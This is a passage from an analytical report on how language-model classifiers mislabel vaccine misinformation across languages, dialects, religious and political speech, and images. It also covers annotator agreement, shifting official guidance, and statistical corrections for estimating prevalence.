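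Dialect can matter as much as language. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled them for sexism. The topic isn't health, but the task is similar, because a classifier has to separate a harmful message from an opinion, a joke or a piece of advice. These are the macro-F1 scores:

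| Classifier | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Four models specialised in Arabic, prompted (average) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Two small Arabic models, fine-tuned (average) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The specialised models did much worse on Egyptian comments, mainly because of false positives. One of them, Fanar, flagged more than twice as many Egyptian comments as the annotators did. The proportion of sexist comments and the strength of the dialect did not fully explain the drop, so a description of the data would not have been enough to predict it. An agency that tested one of these models only on Saudi posts would have overestimated how well it works in Egypt.

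The same experiment compared English and Arabic instructions on the same comments. English instructions scored higher in 34 of 40 comparisons, with an average gain of 0.04 across all 40. Four of the six exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Terra, so the language of the instructions may matter less for a strong model.

Even within one language, plain or informal speech can cause errors. Farid, Alam and colleagues (*Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages*, 2026) translated the transcripts of 286 English videos, mostly about mental health, into Bangla. Small language models picked out the health claims in each transcript. The researchers compared the models' answers with an expert's and combined six scores per video, some for the content and one for the model's performance, into a risk rating for the video.

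They tried the rating on six videos, and two of the results are revealing:

- An accurate video about recovering from obsessive-compulsive disorder used non-standard language, and the model Phi-4 found no claims in it. The rating system treats such a failure as a warning, so it rated the video "high risk".
- A video claiming that vaccines cause autism used technical terms such as "synaptogenesis". Phi-4 extracted its claims fairly well, and the video was rated only "moderate risk", although the researchers had given it the worst possible scores for misleading content and potential harm.

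Farid and colleagues defend the first result as a safeguard, because it sends the video to an expert. But an expert who started with the videos rated highest-risk would reach the harmless one before the vaccine conspiracy theory. Scientific language had the opposite effect in Brazil, where a mention of scientists led most classifiers to flag a message that made no claim.

When people mix languages, a model has to interpret words from one language within the grammar of another. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide to building models for mixed-language text, warns that current models often fail on it and may revert to a dominant language such as English. The evidence on social media posts is more limited. *Small Wins Big* (2026) tested models on sarcasm in mixed Hindi and English, and lists sarcastic sentences that even the best model misclassified. But a model had generated these sentences from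 English originals, and some were unrealistic.

This kind of error could make a vaccine post seem either more or less opposed to vaccines than it is. An invented example is "Vaccine lagwa li, ab free 5G milega!" ("Got the vaccine, now I'll get free 5G!"). A classifier that took the joke literally would flag it as misinformation. If the writer were instead mocking people who trust vaccines, a classifier that relied only on the cheerful tone would label the post as supportive of vaccines.

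### Religion and traditional remedies

The best evidence about religious language also comes from the Arabic comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra flagged as sexist but the native speakers did not, and 35 of them contained religious advice or advice about modesty. The model made these errors even though its prompt included the annotators' definition of sexism, so a good definition reduces the problem but does not remove it.

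Like GPT-5.1 on the WhatsApp messages, GPT-5.6 Terra mostly erred by raising false alarms, which made up 71% to 86% of its errors, depending on the dialect. The small fine-tuned models missed more sexist comments, including 12% to 26% of those that all three annotators had labelled sexist, compared with 3% to 11% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The two OpenAI models erred in the same direction in different languages and on different subjects, but two examples are too few to establish a general pattern. The small models in the Bangla test had the opposite tendency, with high precision and low recall.

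In the Arabic test, GPT-5.6 Terra and the fine-tuned models were wrong on 30% to 45% of the comments that divided the annotators, and on only 9% to 23% of the others. GPT-5.1 may similarly have made a large share of its errors on the 84 tied WhatsApp messages.

Nobody seems to have counted how often religious posts about vaccines are wrongly flagged as misinformation, but these errors could do harm. *Assessment of the Cultural Nuances in COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake* found that religion-related Facebook posts and posts that encouraged people were among the significant predictors of vaccination in Tarrant County's Hispanic population. This doesn't show that the posts caused anyone to get vaccinated, but it does suggest that an agency shouldn't treat religious wording as a sign of misinformation, since it could flag a priest's post urging his parish to get vaccinated.

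Some religious statements about vaccines are also factual claims. For example, the claim that a vaccine is not halal, which is common in the Indonesian tweets, may be true of one product and false of another, depending on the ingredients and which religious authority has ruled on it.

There is little direct evidence on how models label posts about traditional remedies. Farid and colleagues argue that language models often do not understand local health beliefs, including traditional medicine. Their experiment could not test this properly because it used translated English videos, which would contain few Bangladeshi remedies.

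The researchers did measure how many health claims the models overlooked. In Bangla, Phi-4 found 53% of the claims that the expert had identified, and Qwen3-8B found 41%. The claims they missed never get a label. The researchers attribute the low recall partly to limited exposure to everyday Bangla. But in the English originals, Phi-4 found only 31% of the claims and Qwen3-8B again found 41%, so the task was apparently difficult for these models in both languages.

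*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models defaulted to Western treatments when answering African health questions, although about 80% of Africans rely on herbal medicine for primary care. The same gap in knowledge could affect how models label posts, although labelling is a different task from answering questions.

Two invented posts show how a classifier could mislabel posts about folk remedies. One parent writes, "Neem bath for her fever after the measles jab, the way my grandmother did it." Another writes, "Neem baths kept measles out of our village, so we don't need your needles." Only the second makes a false claim about preventing measles. A classifier that flagged every folk remedy would wrongly flag the first post, while one that labelled them all as harmless family stories would miss the second, as the English-language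 models did with the vegetable juice cure.

### Politics and real abuses

The writer of the most widely mislabelled WhatsApp message attacked a politician for failing to buy vaccines. Such complaints seem to be common in Latin America. The Communication Initiative's *Geospatial Vaccine Misinformation Risk on Social Media* summarises a comparison of 247,140 English and 104,445 Spanish tweets about vaccines from August to October 2022. The English tweets often called vaccine mandates a partisan ploy in US politics. Some Spanish tweets instead criticised the governments of Chile, Colombia and Argentina for forcing people to get vaccinated or for not buying enough vaccine.

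Complaints about compulsory vaccination and complaints about vaccine shortages call for opposite stance labels. Someone who objects to compulsion may well oppose the vaccine, while someone who complains of a shortage wants more of it. A model that learned about vaccine politics mainly from American posts might treat both as opposition. This could plausibly cause false alarms, and it fits the confusion between policy criticism and vaccine opposition in English posts.

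However, the comparison can't confirm this, because the researchers had no labels for individual tweets and so could not measure errors. They used topic models, which group posts by the words they share, and then named the groups informally. They also treated a topic about unequal access to vaccines as a possible cluster of misinformation, even though such complaints may be accurate.

Distrust based on real events is perhaps the most sensitive case. In the Tuskegee study, US government researchers withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis for decades, until 1972. Of the 14 studies reviewed in *Determinants of Vaccine Hesitancy among African American and Black Individuals*, 12 mentioned historical mistrust of this kind. Of the 605 tweets in *COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy in Canada*, 24 (4%) linked distrust of the vaccine to the medical mistreatment of marginalised groups, and several named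 Tuskegee.

People draw different conclusions from the same history. Criss, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Advocacy, Hesitancy, and Equity*, read 1,110 US tweets that mentioned race and COVID-19 vaccines. Some writers acknowledged past medical racism and urged Black people to get vaccinated anyway. Others said they would wait until other groups had gone first. A third group claimed that the vaccine was a plan to kill people of colour. These invented posts illustrate the range:

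| Invented post | Stance | Misinformation? |
|---|---|---|
| "Tuskegee was real. So is this virus. I got my shot today." | Supports | No |
| "After Tuskegee, I'm letting everyone else go first." | Hesitant | No |
| "Tuskegee never ended. This shot is how they finish the job." | Opposes | Yes |

A classifier that associated "Tuskegee" with conspiracy theories would flag all three posts. That mistake would be particularly bad for the first two writers, because a health agency would be labelling a true account of government abuse as false. A model could also make the opposite error, recognising Tuskegee as a historical fact but missing the false claim attached to it. None of these three studies tested a classifier, so neither error rate has been measured.

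Criss and colleagues point out that the tweets don't reveal their writers' race either. The tweets show how people discuss a community, which may differ from what its members say themselves.

### Images and voice notes

A text classifier will miss a false claim that appears only in an image. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation*, studied misleading posts with images on X in seven languages. In one example, the text is only "Are you awake yet?", and the claim is in an image that uses melting ice to ridicule concern about global warming.

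Misinformation about vaccination was especially likely to use images from news outlets, which make a claim look more credible. An unaltered screenshot of a real headline can mislead, like the accurate newspaper story about the doctor who died after vaccination. Many current models accept images as well as text, so an agency can reduce these misses by sending both. This costs more per post, and the model still has to identify why a genuine headline is misleading.

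Borenstein and colleagues included only posts that had images and that X users had marked as misleading. Their results therefore describe how people use images to mislead, but can't show what share of vaccine misinformation a text classifier would miss.

None of these tests covered voice notes, which are probably a bigger gap in communities where people prefer speaking to typing. An agency would first have to transcribe the recordings, and any mistakes would carry over into the labels. Such mistakes are likely to be most common for the dialects and mixed languages that are already hard to classify in writing.

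## Who decides what is misinformation, and how reliable are the human labels?

In most of the tests above, two to four people decided what was misinformation, usually using written definitions called a codebook. Mistakes in their labels limit what we can conclude from a classifier's score.

If the reference labels are wrong on 10% of posts, a perfect classifier would score only 90%. A classifier that is right on 90% of posts, and whose errors are unrelated to the annotators' errors, would score 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). One that makes the same mistakes as the annotators would score higher than its true accuracy.

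### Agreement in Texas and in Taiwan

*Assessment of the Cultural Nuances in COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake*, a study of Facebook posts in Tarrant County, Texas, shows that a measure of agreement can be hard to interpret. The researchers collected posts from public pages and groups for 2021 and 2022. Pairs of annotators, each with one member trained in computer science and one in public health, then marked random samples of 1,000 English and 500 Spanish posts as related to COVID-19 vaccines or not. Agreement (kappa) was 0.76 for the English pair but only 0.14 for the Spanish pair, little better than chance.

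The researchers checked the disagreements over the Spanish posts and found that most involved job advertisements that mentioned a vaccination requirement. One annotator counted these as related to vaccines, while the other did not because the advertisements didn't discuss vaccines any further. The annotators eventually agreed to leave them out. The disagreement therefore doesn't seem to mean that the Spanish posts were harder to label or that the annotators were careless.

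In the final data, 60.5% of the English posts and 83.2% of the Spanish posts were labeled relevant, and these shares can be used to estimate how often each pair of annotators agreed. The English estimate below assumes that both annotators marked about 60.5% of posts as relevant. The Spanish estimate assumes that one annotator matched the final labels and the other differed only by marking extra posts as relevant, such as the job advertisements.

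| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on which the pair agreed (estimate) | 88.5% | 84.7% |
| Agreement expected by chance (estimate) | 52.2% | 82.2% |
| Published kappa | 0.76 | 0.14 |

On these assumptions, the Spanish pair agreed almost as often as the English pair. The Spanish pair's kappa was so low because the more lenient annotator accepted nearly every post, which meant the two would have agreed on 82% of posts by chance.

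The researchers then built the rule into a filter that removed posts containing words such as "hiring", "dog" and "heartworm". The filter matched the human labels on about 94% of the sample in each language. But it would remove some posts that are clearly about vaccines, such as this invented example: "They're only hiring vaccinated nurses now. This is coercion."

Annotators labelled 200 posts in each language for stance, misinformation and topic. Two English speakers with backgrounds in computer science and statistics labelled the English posts. Two Spanish speakers and an English speaker who translated the posts labelled the Spanish ones, and the majority decided each label. The annotators found no misinformation in the 185 English and 189 Spanish posts that were relevant.

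GPT-4 matched these misinformation labels 93% of the time in both English and Spanish. However, a classifier that always answered "neither contains nor debunks misinformation" would have scored 98% in English and 99% in Spanish. The samples contained no misinformation, so they couldn't be used to test whether GPT-4 finds it. The researchers had also revised their prompts to fit the same posts, which tends to inflate the scores. For posts about policies and mandates, the revisions raised accuracy from 81% to 90%.

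Because the classes were unbalanced, the researchers ran a second check after GPT-4 had labelled the whole dataset. For each label in each language, one annotator read 25 posts that GPT-4 had given the label and 25 that it had not. For misinformation, the annotator agreed with GPT-4 on 37 of the 50 English posts and 35 of the 50 Spanish posts. This is a more useful test than the first, though it relied on one person's judgement.

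The results of the two checks are hard to reconcile. In the second check, the annotator must have confirmed at least 12 of the 25 flagged English posts and at least 10 of the 25 flagged Spanish posts as misinformation. GPT-4 flagged about 4% of all English posts and 5% of all Spanish posts. If about half of those flags were right, the two earlier samples should have contained roughly seven misinformation posts in total, but the first annotators found none. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the annotators in the two checks probably applied different standards.

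A Taiwanese team got a much higher kappa on a more complicated task. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Influencers and Echo Chambers*, studied 5,818 threads that mentioned vaccines on PTT, a popular Taiwanese forum, in 2021 and 2022. Two trained coders independently sorted 500 of them into categories such as factual news, conspiracy and propaganda, and reached a kappa of 0.91. They developed the codebook during this pilot and settled disagreements through discussion or, if that failed, by consulting a library of false claims from three Taiwanese fact-checking organisations. They then divided the other 5,318 threads between them, so most threads had only one coder.

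A kappa of 0.91 shows that the coders applied the codebook consistently, but it doesn't measure whether the codebook was right. The codebook's "disinformation" category included posts that relied on personal experience to blame vaccines for death, balding, "cyborgism" or myocarditis. Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, is a recognised but rare side effect of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, so two coders could follow the codebook perfectly and both mislabel a true story.

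About half of the misinformation threads were "propaganda", meaning biased or misleading posts with a political aim. The published example mocks a political party by saying that even half its own supporters refuse Medigen, Taiwan's domestic vaccine. Another team might well have labelled this a political insult.

### Why kappa falls when one class is rare

Kappa can change greatly even when annotators disagree on the same number of posts. In each row of this invented example, two annotators label 1,000 posts and disagree on 50, and the two mark equal numbers of posts as misinformation.

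| Posts each annotator marks as misinformation | Posts both mark | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 95% | 50% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 75 | 95% | 82% | 0.72 |
| 30 | 5 | 95% | 94.2% | 0.14 |

When misinformation is rare, two people who almost always answer "no" will agree on most posts by chance. In the last row, the annotators' agreement exceeds chance by only 0.8 points out of a possible 5.8.

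The low kappa reflects a real problem, even though the annotators agree on 95% of posts. Of the 55 posts that at least one annotator marked as misinformation, they agreed on only five. Their labels are therefore unreliable if the agency wants to find misinformation. In the Spanish sample, a similar kappa had less serious consequences because the rarer class was irrelevant posts. Readers need the counts as well as kappa to see which class caused the disagreement.

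A balanced sample can also make annotators look more reliable than they would be in routine monitoring, because kappa tends to fall when one category is rare. Misinformation made up more than a quarter of the PTT threads, and the same coders might have had a lower kappa on a forum where it was scarce.

### Why annotators disagree

Unclear instructions tend to cause disagreements about one kind of post, such as the job advertisements, and a new rule can resolve them. Careless mistakes are more scattered, but many will show up if annotators label some posts twice without seeing their earlier answers.

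Other disagreements arise because a post is ambiguous. One PTT user wrote that many people were having side effects and that young people recover so well that they don't need the vaccine, "right?" Yin and colleagues list this as an example of disinformation, which they define as deliberately deceptive. It could also be a sincere question from a worried person, and no rule can establish the writer's intention from the text alone. Some of the 84 Brazilian WhatsApp messages on which the medical experts split two against two were probably ambiguous in a similar way.

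People can also agree on what a post means but disagree about the evidence. Another PTT post described a woman who had two periods in a month after a Moderna injection. The codebook lists it as fabricated content, although the researchers acknowledge that fabrication is hard to verify from text. In October 2022, the European Medicines Agency's safety committee recommended listing heavy menstrual bleeding as a side effect of the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines. A clinician who knew about this decision would be less likely to call the story fabricated, although the decision doesn't show that the story was true.

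Like a vote across repeated runs of a model, a majority vote among annotators corrects occasional mistakes but not ones that most annotators share. It also makes the label for an ambiguous post look more certain than it is.

### What different reviewers can judge

No single kind of expertise is enough to label every post.

| Reviewer | Can judge best | May miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician or vaccine scientist | Whether a medical claim fits the evidence | Jokes, dialect and local references |
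| Native speaker of the language or dialect | Tone, sarcasm and whether a question is sincere | Errors in unfamiliar medical claims |
| Community member | Local events, rumours, nicknames and religious phrases | False beliefs that are common in the community |

One person may fill more than one of these roles. The post about Medigen shows why language and local knowledge both matter. It calls the party the "Taliban", a pun that replaces one syllable of the Chinese word with one that sounds like "green", the party's colour. A literal translation would probably confuse a clinician. A Taiwanese reader would understand the pun, but would still need polling data to check whether half the party's supporters had refused the vaccine.

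The Tarrant County panels fell partly short of this standard. According to the published descriptions, neither of the two people who labelled the English posts for misinformation had a background in health. For the Spanish posts, one of the three votes came from someone who relied on a translation. Such panels can still label many topics well, but they are less suited to judging subtle medical claims or sarcasm.

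### When official guidance changes

Reviewers also need a standard for deciding what is true. Official guidance is the obvious choice, but in the US it changed sharply on 19 November 2025.

A Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) web page used to state that research had shown no link between vaccines and autism. According to HealthDay's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage* (2025), the new text calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines cause autism. Stobbe (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *CDC Site Now Denies Scientific Conclusion That Vaccines Don’t Cause Autism*, that this contradicts the longtime scientific conclusion.

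The evidence had not reversed. AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC's Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025) cites nearly three decades of research, including dozens of high-quality studies of millions of people, that found no causal link between vaccines and autism. The new wording was still on the CDC's page in July 2026, when Pezzulo (2026) quoted it in the blog post *Let's Talk About the CDC's Warning on Vaccine Safety*. A month later, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had still produced no evidence of a link.

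The new wording sets an impossible standard, because no study can rule out an effect completely. A large study can show only that any effect is smaller than a certain size. By that standard, hardly any statement that something is harmless would count as evidence-based.

The choice of standard now changes the labels, as these invented posts show:

| Invented post | Judged by scientific consensus | Judged by the CDC page |
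|---|---|---|
| "Vaccines don't cause autism. Scientists have checked for decades." | Accurate | Not evidence-based |
| "The CDC says studies haven't ruled out that baby vaccines cause autism." | Accurate quotation, misleading about the evidence | Accurate |
| "Even the CDC admits that vaccines cause autism." | False | False, since the page stops short of this |

An instruction to "follow CDC guidance" may therefore produce different labels from different models. A model whose training text ended before the change will probably apply the old position, while one that can search the web may find the new one. The change also led History of Vaccines, a vaccine education site, to update its article *Why Have Vaccines Been Ruled Out as a Cause of Autism?* with other authoritative sources five days later, according to the article's editorial note.

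The US childhood vaccine schedule has also been unstable. In early 2026, the CDC announced that it was cutting the number of recommended immunisations from 17 to 11, according to CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment*. In March, a federal court temporarily blocked the changes, Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) reports. In August, President Trump signed an order seeking to reduce the recommendations again and to separate the combined MMR vaccine.

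In *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), KFF expected the order to have little immediate effect, partly because states were increasingly setting their own policies. A post saying that "the US recommends 11 vaccines for children" might have been accurate in February and wrong in April, so its reference label needs a date, and perhaps a state.

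### Guidance across countries and languages

Countries recommend different vaccines and doses for legitimate reasons, such as how common a disease is and what the health system can afford. These differences complicate tests of how accurately models answer vaccine questions. VaxEval, the benchmark in *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge*, has 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines. The researchers checked the answers against sources such as the World Health Organization, the CDC and peer-reviewed papers, and the Chinese questions also drew on national and regional authorities.

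The 13 models tested on VaxEval in October 2024 and July 2025 averaged 93.0% on questions about common misconceptions but 82.5% on dosing and recommendations. A classifier based on such a model may therefore be better at recognising a common myth than a false statement about who needs which dose. VaxEval has no posts to label, so it doesn't test this directly.

Whether some of the models' answers count as errors may also depend on the country. In one example, a model recommended two doses of the HPV vaccine, but the answer key required three for people aged 15 or over. That rule matches the long-standing US schedule. Since 2022, however, the World Health Organization has accepted one or two doses for girls and women up to the age of 20, so two doses would be correct for a 16-year-old girl in a country that follows this advice.

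Average accuracy was lower in Spanish (83.7%) and Chinese (80.0%) than in English (86.0%), but the evidence for a real language gap is weak:

- Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning scored only 70.6% in Spanish, which pulled down the average. With a plain prompt and no examples, the models scored 90.3% in Spanish and 85.0% in English.
- One older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 45.5% in Chinese. Without it, the Chinese average would be about 83%.
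- The questions differed between languages. When the researchers limited the English set to questions from health authorities, like the Spanish and Chinese sets, the odds of a correct answer were still more than a third lower in those two languages. But when they put the same 100 questions to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 in all three languages, they found no clear difference.

The few answers that changed with the language were mainly about safety and dosing. An agency should be most careful about relying on a model's own knowledge of these subjects, and could include the current local schedule in the prompt instead.

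### Choosing a standard

Scientific consensus is the best standard for claims about what vaccines do. It draws on evidence from many countries and does not change when a new government takes office. Its main weakness is that someone has to decide what the consensus is, and there may not be one early in an outbreak. It also can't fully determine a vaccine schedule, because the right schedule depends partly on local risks and costs.

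National guidance, which anyone can look up, answers those practical questions and often determines what local clinics offer. It is more trustworthy when the process behind it is sound. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Understanding the Seismic Shift in Maintaining Access to Vaccines in the U.S* describes how, before 2025, dozens of experts and officials spent one to two years reviewing the evidence on a new vaccine before the CDC recommended it.

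The strongest argument against using national guidance as the standard for every claim is that it lets a government judge its own critics. A scientist who contradicted the CDC's new statement about autism would be spreading misinformation by definition. So would a parent who argued for a different vaccine schedule, even though that is an opinion about policy.

Researchers can also record disagreement instead of forcing reviewers' answers into one label. If a dataset stores every reviewer's answer and reason, researchers can score a classifier separately on clear and disputed posts. They can also compare the classifier's estimated probability of misinformation, p, with the share of reviewers who chose that label, s, using the squared difference (p − s)². If reviewers are evenly split, an estimate of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0, and an estimate of 0 or 1 gets a penalty of 0.25.

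This method preserves information that a majority vote discards, but it requires several reviewers per post, and an agency must still decide how to handle ties. It can also make a settled question seem unsettled. If one reviewer in four believes that vaccines cause autism, a score of 0.75 for a post making that claim reflects the reviewers' beliefs rather than the evidence. The CDC's new wording creates the same false impression of doubt.

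A sensible codebook would therefore have coders check claims about what vaccines do against scientific consensus, and claims about what is recommended against the local guidance in force at the time. Coders would record disagreement where a post is ambiguous or the evidence is unsettled. For the hypothetical post "The CDC says nobody has ruled out autism, so skip the MMR", they would make separate entries for the quotation, which is roughly accurate, and for what the post implies about the vaccine, which is misleading.

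## How can labelling errors mislead a health agency?

A classifier with respectable scores can still mislead an agency about how much misinformation there is, which community has most of it and whether it is growing. Errors on individual posts don't cancel out when the agency counts the labels. Most posts contain no misinformation, so even a modest rate of false alarms can produce more false flags than correct ones. If error rates also differ between languages or months, the agency's charts will show differences in misinformation that don't exist.

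### When misinformation is rare

The share of posts that a classifier flags, or apparent prevalence (p), has two parts: the misinformation it finds and the other posts it flags by mistake. If π is the actual prevalence, then

p = recall × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

On the Brazilian WhatsApp messages, GPT-5.1 had a recall of 0.935 and a specificity of 0.739. This is what it would flag elsewhere if both rates stayed the same:

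| Actual prevalence | Correct flags per 1,000 posts | False alarms per 1,000 posts | Share of posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 281 | 183 | 46% | 0.61 |
| 10% | 94 | 235 | 33% | 0.28 |
| 5% | 47 | 248 | 29% | 0.16 |
| 1% | 9 | 258 | 27% | 0.03 |

The first row is close to the test by dos Santos and colleagues, where 30% of the messages were misinformation. If only 5% of posts were misinformation, an agency that took the share of flagged posts as the prevalence would overestimate it almost sixfold.

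The table also shows that false alarms make real changes look smaller. If misinformation rose sixfold, from 5% to 30% of posts, the flagged share would rise by only about 60%, from 29% to 46%. If misinformation disappeared, the classifier would still flag 26% of posts.

Specificity matters most when misinformation is rare. If 5% of posts were misinformation, a classifier with the same recall but a specificity of 0.99 would flag 5.6% of posts, and 83% of its flags would be right.

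### Two communities with the same amount of misinformation

Suppose an agency monitors two language communities, and 10% of vaccine posts are misinformation in both. The numbers are invented.

| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual prevalence | 10% | 10% |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Correct flags per 1,000 posts | 90 | 70 |
| False alarms per 1,000 posts | 45 | 180 |
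| Share of posts flagged | 13.5% | 25% |

Community B appears to have nearly twice as much misinformation as Community A only because of false alarms, in which the classifier flags posts that say nothing false. The agency would probably send its campaign to B as a result. The classifier finds a smaller share of the misinformation in B than in A. Misinformation in A would have to reach 23.5% of posts before A appeared to have as much as B does at 10%.

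Differences in error rates between languages can make misinformation look more common in one language than another when it isn't. Garg and Fetzer tested how often models rejected true health claims in different languages. If the same rates applied to social media posts, misinformation would appear about seven percentage points more common among Persian speakers than English speakers, even if it were equally common in both groups and models caught the same share of it.

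Checking the result with a second model may not reveal the problem. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) had language models score matched content in 23 languages. The scores shifted with the language in a consistent way across models, so two models could agree on the same false difference between languages. Adjusting the scores by a fixed amount for each language helped but did not fully correct them, partly because the shift also varied with the item.

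Human labels can also make languages appear to differ when they don't. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) used texts in nine languages, with a separate team of annotators for each. A difference between two languages could therefore come from the texts or from one team being stricter. An agency that recruits separate reviewers for each community has the same problem, unless the reviewers also label some of the same posts.

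### False trends

Error rates can also change over time. Suppose people in community A start using a new code word for a vaccine, and recall falls from 0.90 to 0.60. If actual misinformation grew from 10% to 14% of posts in the same period, the flagged share would still fall from 13.5% to 12.7%, and the agency might conclude that its campaign was working.

*Addressing machine learning concept drift reveals declining vaccine sentiment* (Müller and Salathé, 2020) provides a real example. People labelled the stance of 11,893 tweets from a set of 57.5 million English tweets about vaccination. Müller and Salathé trained one classifier in August 2018 and left it unchanged for two years, while they retrained another every 90 days on recent tweets. They then calculated a weekly index from −1 (all tweets against vaccines) to 1 (all in favour).

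The retrained version of a simple word-based classifier showed attitudes worsening from mid-2019 and again in 2020. The unchanged version missed this decline completely, and by October 2020 its index was 0.3 points more favourable than the retrained version's. BERT classifiers had the same problem to a smaller degree. Accuracy fell mostly on anti-vaccine tweets, whose content changed faster than that of pro-vaccine tweets. The researchers describe even their retrained BERT classifiers as mediocre, so the exact size of the decline is uncertain.

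A prompted language model doesn't depend on a small set of old examples, so it may cope better. But it learned its slang from text written before a certain date, and replacing it with a newer model creates another break in the trend. Nobody seems to have measured this for vaccine posts, but tests on other tasks found large changes:

- *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini decide whether to accept the same research papers. The share accepted fell by 52 percentage points between the Claude versions and 53 between the Gemini versions. Running the same version again changed five decisions at most.
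- *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of model versions on grading essays. The strictness of the grades changed in all five, sometimes in opposite directions within one model family, so an agency could not apply a standard adjustment after each update.

Labels for posts may be more stable than these overall judgements of quality, but they can still change enough to matter. On the cancer posts from Reddit, an agency that switched from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.0 Flash would have measured a quarter more misinformation in the same posts. Pessianzadeh and colleagues kept only the posts that both models flagged for their later analysis, and they warn that this share (1.3%) reflects a cautious selection and is not an estimate of prevalence.

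### Correcting the count

If the agency knows the classifier's recall and specificity, it can work backwards from the flagged share to the actual prevalence. Multiplying out the first equation gives

p = π × (recall + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for π gives

π = (p + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

This is the 1978 Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct for imperfect diagnostic tests. The numerator removes the false alarms that would occur even if there were no misinformation. The denominator adjusts for the classifier's imperfect separation of the two kinds of post. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the formula fails if recall equals 1 − specificity, because the denominator is then zero. Such a classifier flags misinformation and other posts at the same rate, so its flags contain no information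 about prevalence.

In the 5% example, GPT-5.1 flags 29.47% of posts. The formula's numerator is 0.2947 + 0.739 − 1 = 0.0337 and its denominator is 0.935 + 0.739 − 1 = 0.674, so the result is 0.05, which matches the true 5%. The formula also gives 10% for both communities in the invented comparison if the agency uses each community's own error rates.

The corrected prevalence is only as precise as those error rates. Dos Santos and colleagues measured specificity on 664 messages, so their estimate has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. Varying the specificity within that margin can change the corrected prevalence from 5% to anything between about 0% and 9%.

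Comparisons between groups are even less certain, because each group has its own error rates to estimate. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a difference of 11.3 points between two experimental conditions when an automatic scorer was used. Correcting each condition separately reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, so the corrected data could not show which condition scored higher.

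### When the error rates come from somewhere else

Error rates measured in the language with the most reviewers may not hold in other languages. Suppose an agency applies the Brazilian rates to posts in another language, where recall is still 0.935 and the actual prevalence is 5%, but the specificity is different.

| Actual specificity in the new language | Share flagged | "Corrected" prevalence using Brazilian rates |
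|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 23.7% | −3.6% |
| 0.739 (as in Brazil) | 29.5% | 5.0% |
| 0.70 | 33.2% | 10.5% |
| 0.65 | 37.9% | 17.5% |

A drop of only four percentage points in specificity doubles the estimate. An agency would notice that a negative prevalence is wrong, but 10.5% looks reasonable. In the two-community example, correcting B's figure with A's error rates would give 23.5%, which is only slightly more accurate than the uncorrected 25%.

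*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies the same mistake in a setting where one language model judges the answers of two others. The error from borrowed rates grows in proportion to 1 / (recall + specificity − 1), so it is worst for weak classifiers. In a test on biology questions, borrowed rates made the more accurate model look clearly less accurate. In some simulations, a borrowed correction gave worse results than no correction.

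Borrowed error rates can be wrong even within one language and platform if the test posts were unusual. The published scores for the cancer posts imply that GPT-4o had a specificity of about 0.83 on the test set. At that rate, it would have flagged at least 17% of the remaining forum posts, but it flagged 2.2%. Correcting that figure with the test set's error rates would give an impossible prevalence of about −18%. The specificity was probably lower on the test set because half of its posts were ones that four models had all flagged, so it had a much larger share of accurate posts that look misleading than the forums do.

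Some studies replace negative estimates with zero, including *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which examines scientific reviews. This is reasonable if the true value is close to zero and the estimate is negative by chance. It can also hide that the error rates don't fit the data.

A correction formula cannot recover misinformation that the labels miss entirely. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated checker that flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 faults, and the correction could not recover any of them. A classifier could also miss a rumour that spreads entirely in unfamiliar code words, and the formula would not recover it.

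### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

A safer approach is to have people label a random sample of the same posts that the agency wants to describe. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use such a sample to measure the model's average error and subtract it from the overall count:

estimate = share flagged among all posts − (share flagged in the sample − share of misinformation in the sample)

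For example, a model flags 29.5% of 100,000 posts. Experts label a random sample of 1,000 of the 100,000 posts and find misinformation in 54 (5.4%), while the model flags 300 (30%) of the same sample. The model therefore overstates the share of misinformation in the sample by 24.6 percentage points, and the estimate for all posts is 29.5 − 24.6 = 4.9%. This method needs no separate figures for recall and specificity, and it remains valid whatever causes the model's errors.

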